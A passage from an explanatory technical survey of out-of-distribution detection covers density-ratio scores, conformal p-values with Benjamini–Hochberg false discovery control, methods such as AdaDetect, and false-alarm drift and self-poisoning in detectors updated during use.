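On the radar and DNA data, density alone reverses the ranking of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and using the unlabelled data corrects this. On the medical data, density alone works well, and the ratio does worse than density when OOD inputs are rare. The samples were small, and with π = 0.1 the unlabelled data sometimes contained fewer than ten OOD examples.

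When π = 0, the stream contains no information about OOD data. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also tried adding uniformly distributed artificial points to the stream, which brings back Bishop's assumption when there are no real OOD inputs. With as many artificial points as real ones, the AUROC at π = 0 rose from 0.506 to 0.759 on the heart data and from 0.590 to 0.852 on the thyroid data.

A designer can't determine π itself from the unlabeled stream, because some of the inputs that look familiar could come from the OOD source. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence limit for π and prove that no useful upper limit exists without further assumptions. So a designer can find evidence that the stream contains OOD inputs, but can't show that it contains none.

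### From a ranking to a decision

A detector that ranks inputs well can still raise mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution ones, and one input in 1,000 is OOD. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are correct.

If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow Gaussians with equal variance, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Raising the threshold until half of its alarms are correct would reduce the share of OOD inputs it catches to about 50%, and raising it until nine in ten are correct would reduce that share to about 22%. Even the best possible score may therefore not be good enough to use.

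### Controlling false discoveries

The share of false alarms among all alarms is the false discovery proportion, and its average over repeated samples is the false discovery rate. Conformal p-values make it possible to control this rate without knowing any densities. The designer sets aside ℓ familiar inputs for calibration and gives each new input

p-value = (1 + number of calibration inputs that look at least as unfamiliar) / (ℓ + 1)

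If four of 999 calibration inputs look at least as unfamiliar as the new input, its p-value is 0.005. If the new input is familiar and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, whatever score is used. The chance of a p-value of 0.005 or lower is then at most 0.5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the p-values of m inputs to decide which ones to flag. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target false discovery rate, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose three of ten inputs have p-values of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.028, and the rest have p-values above 0.1. For α = 0.1, the limits αk/m are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, so the procedure flags three inputs. At most about m × t familiar inputs should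 have p-values below a threshold t, and the limits keep this number to at most a share α of the flagged inputs.

*Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) combines this procedure with a score learned from unlabelled data. Its method, AdaDetect, mixes the calibration inputs with the test inputs and trains a classifier to separate this mixture from the remaining familiar data. The score is the estimated probability that an input belongs to the mixture. Every input in the mixture has the same label during training, so the classifier treats the calibration inputs and the familiar test inputs alike, and the p-values stay valid.

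The score of an ideal classifier trained with cross-entropy increases with p_out/p_in, so AdaDetect approximates the optimal ranking for the same reason that Blanchard and colleagues' method does. A poor classifier detects fewer OOD inputs, but the false discovery rate stays below its target.

This guarantee requires enough calibration data, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(ℓ + 1). Flagging 25 of 100,000 inputs at a target of 10% requires p-values of 0.000025 or lower, and so at least 39,999 calibration inputs. If the number of flagged inputs isn't assumed in advance, Marandon and colleagues say more than m/α calibration inputs are needed, which here is a million.

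The guarantee also holds only on average. A procedure with a false discovery rate of 10% could make no false discoveries in nine batches out of ten and only false discoveries in the tenth. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this limitation by bounding the proportion of false discoveries itself.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) also uses information about each input's time, place or group. If attacks on a computer network cluster at certain hours, an odd input at those hours is more suspicious, so the method divides its p-value by a larger weight. With these weights, the full set of scores is no longer exchangeable, so the method pairs each test input with a familiar one that receives the same weight. A familiar test input is equally likely to look more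 or less strange than its partner, so the number of partners that look stranger than their test inputs can be used to estimate the number of false discoveries. The method needs one additional familiar input for every test input.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, look for values that are unusual only in context, such as a number of bicycle rentals that is normal at 8:00 but not at another hour. They compare each input mainly with others from a similar context. Few calibration inputs may be similar enough, so they add test inputs, weighted by an estimated density ratio because some may be OOD. Their proof of false discovery control assumes that contexts have the same distribution in the calibration and test samples. They note that a perfectly estimated ratio could serve as the score directly, but they don't use it this way because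 it is too hard to estimate, and the errors would cancel its theoretical efficiency.

### When familiar data change

Conformal methods compare new data with a reference sample but don't check whether a model is right. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) points out that if a model misdescribes both samples in the same way, a conformal test has nothing to detect. Harmless changes can also trigger alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a safety classifier's scores on recent prompts with its scores on earlier ones. When harmless prompts came from a different mix of sources, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the new prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

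Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar problem across 96 settings with images, text and documents. Detectors with thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate had a 19.4% false-alarm rate on new in-distribution data.

Updating a detector during use can make it worse. Some detectors add the most unfamiliar-looking inputs to a memory of OOD examples. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, familiar ones are added instead, which makes similar inputs look more like OOD inputs, so they enter the memory too. When at most 10% of inputs were OOD and the OOD inputs arrived in bursts, familiar inputs came to fill over 90% of the memory, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Balachandran prevents this by testing each candidate against a fixed set of familiar inputs, which protects the original ranking but does not improve it.

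No method can fully separate harmless change from OOD inputs without labels. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs. In a stream of 1,000 inputs, 50 are OOD and look exactly like the strangest tenth of the 950 familiar ones, so 145 inputs look strange. An observer who knew this could flag all 145 and stay within the limit, because only 95 of them are familiar. But the same stream could arise if all 1,000 inputs were familiar and strange ones had become more common. A detector that respects the limit in that case can flag only 100 of the 145, so on average it catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs in the original case. Balachandran's procedure for resetting the threshold kept the false-alarm rate below 10% in all 1,695 tested cases with such a change. It retained a median of 67% of the detections possible with a threshold set on labelled data.
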